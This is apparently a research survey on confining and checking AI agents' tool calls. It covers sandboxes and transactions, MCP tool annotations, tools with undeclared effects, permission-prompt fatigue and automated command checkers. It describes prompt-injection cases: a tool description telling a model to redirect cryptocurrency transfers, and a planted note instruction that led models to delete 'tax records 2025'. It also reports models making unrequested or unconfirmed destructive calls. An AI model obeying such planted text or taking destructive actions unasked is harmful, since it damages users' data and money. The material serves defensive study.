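Cordon runs each task as a transaction. File changes go to a temporary copy, and shell commands run in a sandbox with the network off by default. Messages and requests to outside services wait in an outbox. At the end of the transaction, Cordon checks the files and the outbox together, then either applies the file changes and releases the outbox or discards both.

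The check uses a record of which results the agent used in each later step. In the main example in *Cordon*, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message to colleagues. Each call looks routine, but the record shows that the message came from logs containing a secret, so Cordon can hold the message even if the summary omits the key.

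Cordon's developers tested it on 45 workflows, each of which included a forbidden effect. Without protection, the agent carried out the forbidden effect in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defences, such as rules for individual tools, prevented 14, and Cordon prevented all 45. But the developers built these workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon is designed to catch, and the rules Cordon enforces also define what counts as a violation. The result shows that the mechanism works as designed, but provides little evidence about how it handles risks the developers didn't think of.

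The average task took 31.4 seconds with Cordon when the user approved every request, and 25.6 seconds without it. Workflows averaged about one approval request each. On small sets of ordinary tasks from two public benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

Atomix, which Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe, treats effects differently depending on whether it can delay or reverse them:

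| Kind of effect | Example | While the task runs | If the task fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bufferable | A change to data in memory | Atomix postpones the change | Atomix discards it |
| Reversible | A hotel reservation | The tool makes the reservation | Atomix cancels the reservation |
| Irreversible | A confirmation email | Atomix holds the call | Atomix drops the call |

A cancellation may cost a fee, and other people may already have acted on the reservation.

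Atomix also prevents agents from acting on outdated information, for example when one agent cancels an order while another changes its delivery address. Each transaction T has a number e(T) that marks its place in the order of work. For each resource r, Atomix keeps a counter, frontier(r), which advances when earlier work on r has finished. T can commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or may change.

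If another transaction has meanwhile changed something that T read, Atomix aborts T and tries again.

These rules determine when an effect may happen, but not whether the user would want it. Developers can add their own check for that. In a test with 22 invalid transactions, Atomix committed all of them without such a check and none with it.

Mohammadi and colleagues also ran 500 trials in which a task failed or became invalid before its email was due to be sent. Atomix released none of these emails, and it released all the emails in 500 matching trials where they were valid. A system that only tries to reverse effects afterwards sent 400 of the 500 unwanted emails. Atomix's own processing takes 7.7 microseconds per step, negligible next to a typical tool call.

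This success depends on correct labels. Every tool needs an *adapter*, about 17 lines of code that specify which resources a call may touch and what kind of effect it has. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabeled the email tool, Atomix let out 300 of the 500 unwanted emails. Listing resources too narrowly allows conflicting changes, while listing them too broadly only makes other work wait.

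An honest mistake could cause this. A developer who relied on the description of `write_file` would label it as a reversible file edit. Atomix would then run the tool immediately, and the metrics message would go out. If the task failed, Atomix would restore the old file and could report that it had undone everything.

Cordon also depends on declarations, because developers have to specify what each tool reads, writes and sends. Its sandbox gives some protection against false declarations. If `write_file` ran as a local command and its declaration didn't mention the network, any attempt to send a message over the network would fail. Cordon rejects calls whose effects can't be described, or records that they crossed its boundary. Cordon's developers accept that its guarantees may not cover tools with effects it can't observe.

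### Wrong actions inside the boundary, and useful ones outside it

Critics point out that a tool can do harm without leaving its sandbox. Bühler and colleagues tested a time server whose description instructs the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another address. AgentBound couldn't stop this because the time server stayed within its permissions, and the transfer would go through a different server that was allowed to make them. AgentBound also let through an attack that sent malicious commands to a database, because the server needed access to that database to work.

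Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, see this as a fault in permissions generally. For example, permission to call `mail.send` doesn't specify which mail the agent may send. They propose giving an agent a set of permitted effects for each task, such as what it may disclose, to whom, and how much it may spend. They prove that enforcing these limits is sound, but only if every tool has a true *effect contract*, a statement of what its operations do. Defining limits by effect would make them much more useful, but it brings back the need to know what each tool does.

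Supporters of confinement can reply that a limit on the damage is still worth having, and that software can inspect an action before releasing it. In one test in *Cordon*, a cleanup command deleted many files inside a folder it was allowed to change. An ordinary sandbox would have permitted this, but Cordon aborted the command because the number of deletions exceeded a limit in the policy. This kind of inspection works only when software can interpret the effects, as it can with a list of deleted files. It may not be able to interpret a request to an unfamiliar service.

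A fixed boundary can also block useful work, because agents often need a folder or website that nobody anticipated. AgentBound asks for consent again whenever a server needs a different folder, and users who see many such requests may stop reading them. If the tool works on a temporary copy instead, it can change files freely, and the user decides only once, after seeing the actual changes. *Aegis OS* (2026) gives each coding agent such a workspace so that it can edit files without prompting the user.

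Delaying requests to outside services is harder. While Atomix holds a call, the agent receives only a notice that the call is queued. That is enough for sending an email, but if the agent needs the service's response to choose its next step, it has to wait or guess.

With confinement, nobody has to predict what a local tool will do, but somebody still has to predict what the task needs, and a declaration or an analysis of the code is often the best guide. Mistakes about the tool are then less dangerous. If a declaration omits network access and a sandbox enforces the declaration, a tool that tries to send a message fails, and the message stays on the machine. If the boundary is too wide, the tool can do anything inside it, so a user who doesn't know what to allow should start with very little. Systems that use declarations to decide which effects to hold back lose this protection wherever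 no sandbox enforces the declarations, because they don't hold back an effect that the declaration omits.

A user can't confine a tool that runs on somebody else's machine. A local sandbox can block the connection or limit what the tool receives, but once the request has gone out, the user has to rely on the operator's account of what happens next.

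## Can a tool's own declaration be trusted?

When a tool runs on someone else's machine, the caller may have only the operator's statements to rely on. Local tools need declarations too, because AgentBound, Cordon and Atomix all rely on someone to state what each tool does. The Model Context Protocol already lets a server make such statements through annotations attached to each tool. Their value depends on whether they are true and whether clients and models use them.

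### Four hints with cautious defaults

Since March 2025, MCP servers have been able to give each tool four true-or-false annotations. If a server omits one, clients should assume that annotation's default value. The last two columns of the table show how the annotations apply to `write_file`, the tool with the undisclosed metrics message.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | `write_file`, judged by its description | `write_file`, judged by its code |
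| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | false | false | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | true | true | true |
| `idempotentHint` | A client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments | false | true | false, because each call sends another message |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool interacts with outside entities | true | false | true |

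A developer who relied on the description would get two of the four wrong. Even the correct values only loosely bound the tool's effects, since they don't identify which file the tool overwrites or which server receives the message. `readOnlyHint` also covers fewer effects than a reader might expect. A tool that sends a private document to an outside search service has the effect of disclosing it, but because the tool changes nothing, it could arguably carry the label truthfully.

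A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, also states that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

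Under this rule and the defaults, an untrusted server's annotations are almost useless to the client. The defaults already assume the worst, so a client that believed an annotation that differs from them would be less careful, and a malicious developer would choose exactly those values. An annotation that matches the defaults only repeats what the client should already assume.

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the creators of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), asked when reviewing the original proposal how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. In a March 2026 blog post, the MCP maintainers describe the outcome as a compromise, in which every annotation is a hint and each client decides how much weight to give it.

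The maintainers defend hints mainly for servers that the user has reason to trust. A company that runs its own servers can let its agents call read-only tools without a prompt and require confirmation for destructive ones. Hints can also be one input to a policy engine, a program that applies rules such as "block open-world tools once the session has read private data". The maintainers argue that such a program can work despite some wrong labels if it checks them against other evidence. They recommend network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee against leaks.

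A fixed label has to cover a tool's most dangerous use. If `manage_files` can both read and delete files, its developer has to label it destructive, and clients will then treat every read as a possible deletion. Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, one of several proposals to extend the annotations, would let a client send the arguments first and receive annotations for that call. This would replace a bound on the tool with a tighter bound on the call, much as filling the slots in a footprint does. But the server's answer would be no more reliable than its original label, and a remote server would receive the arguments before anyone had approved the call.

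Another proposal, SEP-1913 from GitHub and OpenAI, would label the data that tools return, for example as private or as coming from an outside source, so that a client could track it through later calls. Labels on the tools themselves can't track data this way. A tool that searches email is fairly safe on its own, but not in a session where the agent also reads an attacker's web page and can post messages. The Model Context Protocol interest group that reviews these proposals lists both as drafts.

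The maintainers suggest asking whether each new annotation is a hint or a contract. If it is useful only when true, they think other parts of the system should enforce it. By that test, `readOnlyHint` itself is close to a contract, because skipping a prompt is safe only if the label is true.

### How many tools carry annotations

Two measurements from the summer of 2026 give very different answers. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July and requested the tool list of every server with a remote address. Of these 9,234 servers, 4,838 returned a total of 98,291 tools. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random in August from those that users install and run locally through npm, a JavaScript package registry. Only 195 started, and they offered 2,766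 tools.

| Measurement | Tools with at least one annotation | Tools with none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trofimov and Novikov, all remote tools | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| Trofimov and Novikov, without the largest publisher | 52.8% | 47.2% |
| Afsar, random sample of local servers | 41.2% | 58.8% |

Most of the difference comes from one publisher, pipeworx-io, which offers 44,227 tools, or 45.0% of the census. Each has all four annotations set, mostly to the same values. The census counts each tool once, so this publisher's template has nearly as much influence on the result as all other publishers combined.

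The remaining gap of about 12 percentage points could reflect a real difference between hosted and local servers, or just chance. In Afsar's sample, 72 servers annotated all their tools and 122 annotated none, so the sample contains fewer than 200 independent decisions. The largest server offers 300 tools, and its developer's choice alone moves the overall share by nearly 11 points. Both measurements also leave out the many servers that didn't respond or start.

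*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools, or 17.5%, the lowest of the three counts. The share depends so heavily on which servers are counted that no single figure describes MCP as a whole.

An annotation can also be present but uninformative. In the census, 65.8% of tools set `destructiveHint`, but most of those are also labelled read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Only 12.9% of tools carry a `destructiveHint` that applies, and 3.1% use it to warn of a destructive operation. Excluding the largest publisher barely changes these two figures.

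Destructive tools may be rare, but many of them carry no warning. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the code of tools from 1,000 repositories in the registry and estimates that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive annotation nor a confirmation step of their own. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 43% to 88%. When a tool has neither, the user's protection depends on whether the client follows the cautious defaults.

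### How often a description leaves out an effect

Most tools do have a plain-language description, and Shi and colleagues compared 19,200 tools' descriptions with their code. The tools came from 2,214 servers written in Python. Let Φ_claim be the function that the description promises and Φ_act the function that the code performs. Let Ψ_claim and Ψ_act be the disclosed and the real effects. A tool is inconsistent if

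Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim.

The second condition, which `write_file` meets, covers undeclared effects. Shi and colleagues count three kinds: lasting changes to the system, sensitive data sent to an outside destination, and heavy use of resources such as disk space. The condition covers only effects missing from the description, so a description that mentions an effect the code never has can still pass, just as a sound bound can include changes that never happen.

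Shi and colleagues found 1,907 inconsistent tools, or 9.93% of the total. The total includes 2,170 tools with no description to compare. Without them, the rate is 11.20%. Inconsistent tools appeared on 35% of the servers.

In 75.2% of cases the main fault was a mismatch in function rather than a hidden effect. The most common mismatch was a tool that did less than its description promised. Such a tool wastes the agent's time but usually has no effects beyond those described, unless the missing part is a safeguard. For example, one tool for placing orders on a financial exchange is described as asking for the user's explicit approval, but its code submits the order immediately.

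Undeclared side effects were the main fault in 24.8% of cases, or about 470 tools, which is 2.5% of all those collected. One tool is described as saving generated code to a file, but it also makes the file executable. Another, described as only echoing a message, adds a secret key to its reply. The real number is higher because Shi and colleagues count each tool only under its main fault, and some tools counted under other faults also have undeclared effects.

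Reading that much code by hand is impractical, so Shi and colleagues built a detector called DCIChecker. It collects a tool's code, along with the functions it calls up to three levels deep, and sends them to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It prompts the model twice, once to check whether the description and code are consistent and once to check whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers conflict, a third request decides between them.

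The wording of the question made a large difference. On 400 tools the researchers checked by hand, the first question alone found only 47% of the inconsistencies. The second found all of them, but about a fifth of its warnings were false. The complete procedure found 97.46% of the inconsistent tools (its recall), and 96.00% of its warnings were correct (its precision).

That recall is too flattering for the full collection. The hand-checked sample contained 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it hadn't. Eight of the flagged tools were in fact consistent, and five of the unflagged ones were inconsistent. But in the full collection DCIChecker flagged only 1,907 tools and passed 15,123. If the same error rates hold there, the number of inconsistent tools is about

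0.96 × 1,907 + 0.025 × 15,123 ≈ 1,831 + 378 = 2,209.

That would be 13% of the tools with descriptions, and DCIChecker would have found about 83% of them. The estimate is rough because it depends on only five missed cases. A client that used such a detector to approve tools should still expect it to approve some with undeclared effects.

### What clients do with the labels

Annotations are meant for clients, but few clients use them. Yao and colleagues traced how 41 open-source applications and development kits handle an ordinary tool call by default. In 39 of them, labelling a tool destructive made no difference. Some ask for approval regardless of the label, and 32 have no approval step. VS Code, a code editor, skips its prompt for tools labelled read-only, but only Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, uses the annotations to determine whether to ask for approval of a destructive tool.

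Server developers often assume that clients will stop destructive calls. One server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default for this reason. But the July 2026 revision of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends, and doesn't require, that a person always be able to deny a call.

Yao and colleagues also tested the effect of an annotation alone. They built a server with a tool for deleting notes and connected it to agents through four development kits. The user wanted to remove one note, but the list of notes contained a planted instruction to also delete another, called "tax records 2025". When the tool had only an annotation, four low-cost models tried to delete the extra note in 180 runs and succeeded every time, while a fifth model never tried.

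If clients followed the defaults, most of this gap would close. Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 41 clients and found that in 74.9% of pairs, the client would run the tool with no enforced approval. If every client asked for approval before running any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, the share would fall to 5.4%, though users would also see many more prompts for harmless tools.

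In the last 5.4% of pairs, a destructive tool is labeled as safe. Counting tools that the researchers' first search missed raises the figure to at least 10.6%. Missing approval steps are therefore a much bigger problem today than false labels, but false labels would be the main remaining problem if clients improved.

Developers may have chosen some of those labels in good faith. MCP distinguishes destructive changes from additive ones, so a developer could reasonably label an email tool non-destructive, although Yao and colleagues count sending messages as destructive.

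People who agree on a definition can still apply it differently. For *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko, Redchych and two language models separately labelled 49 functions that change a simulated system, and all four agreed on 38. They disagreed, for example, on whether overwriting a file, removing an empty folder or filing a support ticket was destructive. So an accurate label can still mislead a client whose developer understood "destructive" differently.

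### Whether models act on what they are told

A model might use declarations even if the client doesn't. Kovalenko and Redchych tested this under favourable conditions in EffectWorld, a simulated office in which every tool has a reliable declaration. Each tool belongs to one of four classes:

- *pure* tools compute a result from their arguments alone;
- *read* tools look at the state without changing it;
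- *write* tools make changes that someone can correct later;
- *destructive* tools do something that nobody can take back, such as deleting data, contacting other people or spending money.

The declaration also includes the tool's footprint and whether a client can safely repeat a call. With these details, an ordinary program can check an agent's work without a human or another model as judge. The program replays the recorded calls from the same starting state and applies three rules: the user must have confirmed a proposal before any destructive call, the agent must not repeat a write that is unsafe to repeat, and the agent must read a resource before changing it. The program uses the footprints to tell whether a read and a later write concern the same resource. The agent also fails a task if it changes anything outside the goal.

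Before training, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks. After training on correct examples, it broke none of the three rules on such tasks, and its success rate rose from 53% to 99%.

Kovalenko and Redchych then gave the trained model an online shop's tools, which it had never seen. With their main training recipe, it solved 83% of the shopping tasks, up from 74% for the original model. But unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds rose from 7 to 24 in 547 tasks. The model had apparently learned to ask before using particular office tools rather than before any irreversible action, and it had lost some of its original caution.

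This model had been given only each tool's name, description and parameters, not the declarations. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore trained another version with the effects written into the descriptions. They also renamed the office tools in a third of the simulated examples so the model couldn't rely on names. The new version made 19 unconfirmed calls in the shop, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

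All of these models had at most four billion parameters and trained on one simulated office with 18 tools, so larger models may well generalise better. Still, every tool in the test had a declaration and none was deceptive, so the models lacked the usual reasons to ignore one.

*CAREFUL-Bench* included some larger models and didn't train them. It uses 800 multi-turn conversations from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calling. Kovalenko and Redchych added MCP-style hints to the documentation of all 128 functions and tested eight models, including Claude Haiku 5.5. No model's success rate changed significantly. The number of destructive calls that the task didn't require fell for three models (from 201 to 193 for Claude Haiku 5.5) and rose for five (from 256 to 301 for Qwen3-8B).

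The prompt contained no instruction to use the hints, and Kovalenko and Redchych haven't tested whether adding one would help. The standard benchmark also discourages caution, because its simulated user never answers questions and a model that stops to ask fails that part of the task.

In a separate test, *CAREFUL-Bench* used a simulated user who did answer. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive action, no model completed more than six with every such action confirmed. These missing confirmations are less concerning than the unrequested destructive calls, because the user had already asked for the required actions and many people would find a second request for permission annoying.

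Until models do better, declarations are more useful to the interpreter, the ordinary software that carries out the model's requests. The interpreter can apply a rule such as "ask before any destructive call" every time, even when an attacker has manipulated the model.

### Who could vouch for a declaration

An honest declaration from a known developer is useful because it lets a client limit its prompts to the calls that need them. MCP's four labels restrict how much a declaration can convey. A client would learn far more from footprints, which Kovalenko and Redchych consider easy to write because each tool needs only one pattern, a class and a flag. A client still cannot establish some properties of an opaque tool, whatever its developer declares, and Trofimov and Novikov derive four such limits.

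Labelling a destructive tool read-only is worse than the reverse, because it removes a necessary confirmation prompt instead of adding an unnecessary one. Mistakes also cluster on particular servers. Shi and colleagues found that 8.27% of the servers accounted for 60.30% of the inconsistent tools, so one false description is a good reason to check everything else on the same server.

If a tool's developer may be malicious, a label that marks the tool as safe is worthless, because a malicious developer would write the same label as an honest one. But a client that believes a false warning loses only some time, so it can add restrictions based on unverified labels but should never remove any because of them.

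A declaration is best vouched for by someone who can examine the tool's code but did not develop it. A company could have its own staff label the tools it uses, and ignore the labels that servers supply. Shi and colleagues recommend that registries and marketplaces check descriptions against code before publication and show users the result. Such automated checks would catch many honest mistakes, but would probably be less reliable against a developer who had already tested a deceptive tool on the same detector.

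A compiler can also verify the effects of a tool written in a suitable language. For other tools, testers can run the code and record what changes, as Kovalenko and Redchych did to produce most of the declarations in *CAREFUL-Bench*. Their runs showed, for example, that repeating a file deletion is harmless in the simulator but repeating a copy isn't. Like Caruca's trial runs, such tests can show that a declaration is false but can't prove that it's true.

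These checks apply only to the code somebody examined or ran. For a hosted tool, someone with access to the operator's machines would also have to confirm that those machines run the same code.

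## How much useful work does a sound bound cost?

Sound bounds are usually loose, so a cautious system that relies on them refuses some harmless calls. The rarer harmful calls are, the more these refusals matter. In a hypothetical run of 1,000 tool calls, 5 are harmful. A sound checker flags all 5, along with 199 (20%) of the harmless calls. An unsound checker that looks only for familiar signs of danger flags 4 of the harmful calls and 10 harmless ones.

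| | Sound checker | Unsound checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful calls flagged | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Harmless calls flagged | 199 of 995 | 10 of 995 |
| Total alerts | 204 | 14 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 2.5% | 29% |

In general, if a share p of all calls is harmful, and a checker flags a share d of the harmful calls and a share f of the harmless ones, the share of its alerts that are real is

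dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

When the share of harmful calls, p, is this small, the false-alarm rate f matters far more than the detection rate d. Even if the sound checker's bounds were so tight that it flagged only 2% of harmless calls, about four in five of its alerts would be false.

If the system refuses every flagged call, the sound checker prevents all the harm but also blocks 199 legitimate calls. The unsound checker blocks 10 legitimate calls and lets one harmful call through. If the system asks a person instead, the result depends on how carefully that person reads the alerts.

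### What a long list of alerts does to a reviewer

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers answered permission prompts during a coding session. At some point each tester saw a prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

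If the reviewer in the example does equally badly, catching 17% of the harmful calls among the first 50 alerts and 5% after that, they would stop about 0.4 harmful calls on average with the sound checker's 204 alerts, and about 0.7 with 14 alerts. The sound checker would therefore protect the user slightly less, even though it flagged every harmful call. In both cases, most of the harmful calls would still go ahead.

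Anthropic published the experiment to explain why its automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands, was becoming the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Still, figures from real use are consistent with the experiment's result. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. The 97% figure proves little by itself because most commands are harmless, but the rejected plans suggest that people seem willing to refuse a proposal they can judge.

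Approval prompts are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on files. A loose bound such as "may write files" would hardly help the user judge such a command.

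Users can also turn the alerts off. When Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, questioned 16 people before a user study, only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. After that click, even a sound checker no longer protects them. Their system, ConLeash, lets the user approve a bound, such as searches within one folder, instead of the whole tool. In the study, 41.9% of calls fell within a bound the user had already approved, so they ran without a prompt. ConLeash uses a language model to work out what each call touches, so its bounds aren't sound, but it shows how a tighter bound can reduce the number of prompts.

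People can see fewer permission prompts and still make worse decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately let through about 40% of those 7. Others, who first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18 but let through about 60%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved most of what they were asked about.

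Even so, the people who approved each action did much better than Anthropic's testers. The approvers saw few prompts, in plain language, and 39% of those prompts were for actions they were supposed to refuse. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and the two studies don't show how much each one contributed.

### Recovering precision with a sandbox for each call

Adam and colleagues try to keep a sound bound without so many needless refusals. Their prototype works on tool servers written in Rust, a language whose strict rules make effects easier to find:

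1. The tool's developer runs an analysis that starts at each tool's entry point and finds every standard-library function with an effect that the code could reach, directly or through other functions. It summarises them in the synopsis.
2. The developer replaces those functions with sandboxed versions. Each takes an extra argument, a configuration that lists what this particular call may touch, and fails if the operation falls outside it.
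3. A second pass of the analysis checks the developer's work. It looks for effects that bypass the sandbox and for code that could alter the configuration on the way there.
4. The server sends the synopsis to the client when it connects. Before each call, the client compares the synopsis with the user's current policy. It either refuses the call or sends it with a configuration written for that call.

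The synopsis of `write_file` doesn't limit where the tool writes, so a client whose policy is "write only in the workspace" has to refuse every call. Once the developer sandboxes the file write, the client can allow the call, because the sandbox will check the path when it is known. The analysis then only has to show that every write goes through the sandbox, which is much easier than predicting where the writes will go. The sandbox doesn't cover the metrics message, so the client still refuses the tool whenever the session involves sensitive code.

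Tools that start other programs need a different sandbox. The prototype runs those programs under `try` and sends their network traffic through a proxy that permits only listed domains.

Adam and colleagues compared four levels of protection in three scenarios. Each scenario had an intended variant, which the protection should allow, and an unwanted one, which it should block:

- **`.env` file.** A developer asks the agent to save a key in the project's `.env` file and add instructions to the global shell configuration. In the unwanted variant, the model guesses the wrong folder for the key.
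- **Sensitive code.** A developer works on an open-source library and a proprietary application through the same server. In the unwanted variant, the server sends the metrics message.
- **`git push`.** The agent publishes a project. In the unwanted variant, the project contains a secret key.

| Protection | `.env` file: intended / unwanted | Sensitive code: intended / unwanted | `git push`: intended / unwanted |
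| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Allowed / allowed | Allowed / allowed | Allowed / allowed |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | Blocked / blocked | Allowed / allowed | Allowed / allowed |
| Static analysis alone | Blocked / blocked | Allowed / blocked | Allowed / blocked |
| Analysis with a sandbox for each call | Allowed / blocked | Allowed / blocked | Allowed / blocked |

Static analysis alone blocked every unwanted variant, but it also blocked the intended task in the `.env` scenario because it couldn't show that the writes would stay in permitted places. The fixed sandbox stopped only one of the three unwanted variants, and it also blocked the intended `.env` task because it forbids changes to shell configuration files. The combination handled all six cases correctly.

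Adam and colleagues chose the scenarios to illustrate the problem, so one refusal in three intended tasks doesn't show how often static analysis blocks useful work in general. The table also leaves out some of what static analysis blocked. In the `git push` scenario, static analysis alone disallowed all shell commands once the session contained the key, including any harmless ones the developer might have wanted next.

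The experiment used a single server and replayed recorded sessions. Replaying gives each protection the same calls, but it can't show whether an agent would recover from a refusal. Adam and colleagues also assumed that something supplies the right policy before each call, and so knows whether `.env` holds a secret. In the `git push` scenario, knowing this is most of the difficulty. They also rely on developers to add the sandboxes, so a tool without them gets only the static analysis and its refusals.

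Many tool servers use Python or JavaScript, where Adam and colleagues expect a sound analysis to be much harder and to refuse more valid calls. Even finding where a tool's code begins can be difficult. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) found that only 54 of 100 Python servers and 30 of 100 JavaScript or TypeScript servers declared their tools in the simplest way. The paper's analyser for such servers looks for particular vulnerabilities and doesn't try to bound all effects. It found 30 of 32 known cases. Across 15,452 repositories it reported 549 groups of suspicious data flows, from which manual review confirmed 118 vulnerabilities.

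A simpler analyser in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) did worse, missing all seven JavaScript servers in a collection of deliberately vulnerable servers. Running the servers in a sandbox exposed all seven.

### CARE: fewer refusals and some missed dangers

Other researchers give up soundness from the start. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each shell command before it runs, using the command's structure, the program it starts, the paths it names and its resemblance to known attacks. It lets commands with low scores run, blocks those with high scores and sends doubtful ones to a language model. CARE's inputs don't include the user's request or the code of any script that the command starts.

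Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands. The 220 dangerous ones came mostly from public collections of attack tests, and the 329 safe ones mostly from a public collection of everyday commands. CARE caught 75.9% of the dangerous commands and blocked three of the safe ones (0.91%). It took 2.32 milliseconds on average and called the model only 23 times. When they switched the model off and blocked every doubtful command, CARE caught the same share of dangerous commands and took 0.34 milliseconds, but it blocked six safe ones.

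Dangerous commands made up 40% of this test, far more than in ordinary work, so Liu and colleagues calculate the results for 10,000 commands if 1% were dangerous (first row below). The second row uses the same arithmetic for a stricter setting that they tested without the model, where CARE caught 96.8% of the dangerous commands and flagged 23.1% of the safe ones.

| Setting | Dangerous commands caught | Dangerous commands missed | Safe commands blocked | Share of alerts that are real |
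| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 76 | 24 | 90 | 46% |
| Stricter | 97 | 3 | about 2,290 | 4% |

The two rows resemble the invented checkers, except that the stricter setting still isn't sound. When Liu and colleagues tightened it further, CARE flagged more safe commands but caught no more dangerous ones. Some dangerous commands show none of the signs it checks for.

Without a checker, an agent solved 57.3% of 300 everyday shell tasks in one step, and with CARE it solved 57.0%. Granite Guardian, a general safety model from IBM, caught more of the dangerous commands in the main test (82.3%) but also flagged 45.9% of the safe ones. With it, the agent solved only 36.7% of the tasks. Giving the agent up to five turns recovered only part of the loss, raising the share solved to 49.3% with Granite Guardian and 65.3% without a checker.

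CARE did less well on commands from other sources, blocking 8% to 13% of the safe ones. Liu and colleagues also had a language model write 600 attack commands and ran them in a sandbox. Without a checker, 74.8% ran successfully, compared with 52.5% with CARE. Switching off the referrals reduced this to 37.3%. In the main test, the referrals had let through safe commands that would otherwise have been blocked, but here they let through dangerous ones, perhaps because the model judging the commands had also written them.

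Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a similar tradeoff in a product. A fast first stage blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of real actions that exceeded the agent's instructions. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags. Together, the two stages block only 0.4% of harmless actions but miss 17% of those that exceeded instructions. Both miss rates come from just 52 actions.

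### What each mistake costs

In the invented example, the sound checker catches one more harmful call than the unsound one but flags 189 more harmless calls. If the system refuses every flagged call, the sound checker is worth using only when one harmful call does more harm than 189 needless refusals. CARE's figures show a similar tradeoff. Without the model, and when 1% of commands are dangerous, the stricter setting blocks about 100 more safe commands for each extra dangerous one it catches.

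Preventing a reversible effect is usually not worth 100 needless refusals. If an agent spoils a source file under version control, the user can restore it in seconds. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's checker doesn't examine edits inside the project folder. But 100 needless refusals may be worth accepting to prevent an unwanted payment, the publication of a key or the deletion of a database with no backup.

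A system can therefore save the strict check for calls that could do something irreversible. Suppose that in the example, all 5 harmful calls but only 100 of the 995 harmless ones could do so. A sound checker that flagged the 5 harmful calls and 20% of those 100 would raise 25 alerts instead of 204. But someone has to identify these calls, and an incomplete description can lead to mistakes. Running local tools on a temporary copy of the disk with the network off makes such mistakes less dangerous. When the system asks a person for permission, it could show which kind of effect is at stake, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable.

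Refusals also vary in how much they disrupt the agent's work. Anthropic's checker returns a reason to the agent, which usually finds another way, so a mistaken block adds one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user. An agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions at the first stage's false-positive rate of 8.5%, or after 5,000 at a rate of 0.4%.

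Retrying doesn't help if the task itself needs the forbidden effect. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, switched individual protections on and off in six coding agents while planted material tried to misdirect them:

| Protection | Fall in attack success | Fall in task requirements met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network switched off | 56.3 points | 24.5 points |
| Read-only mode | 7.5 points | 34.0 points |
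| List of permitted commands | 48.1 points | 1.5 points |

Of the 162 requirements lost to the network restriction, 161 needed the network. The list of permitted commands caused few losses because the agents could do almost all the legitimate work with those commands. Zhu and colleagues tested each of these protections on only two tasks, so the figures depend heavily on what those tasks happened to need. In TACIT's test on real software bugs, restricting file and shell access through types lowered the score by only 1.6 points.

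### No common set of calls

None of these studies compares a sound analysis with a checker like CARE on the same calls. Adam and colleagues used three scenarios, while the CARE evaluation used 549 separate commands. It is therefore unknown how many of those commands a sound analysis would have refused, or whether CARE would have stopped the metrics message.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing a common test. It includes 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command but a tool that does only what it should. The paper's own system, Caper, runs each command in a container, gives a language model a report of what changed, and then keeps the changes or rolls them back.

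| Check | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Language model that reads the conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
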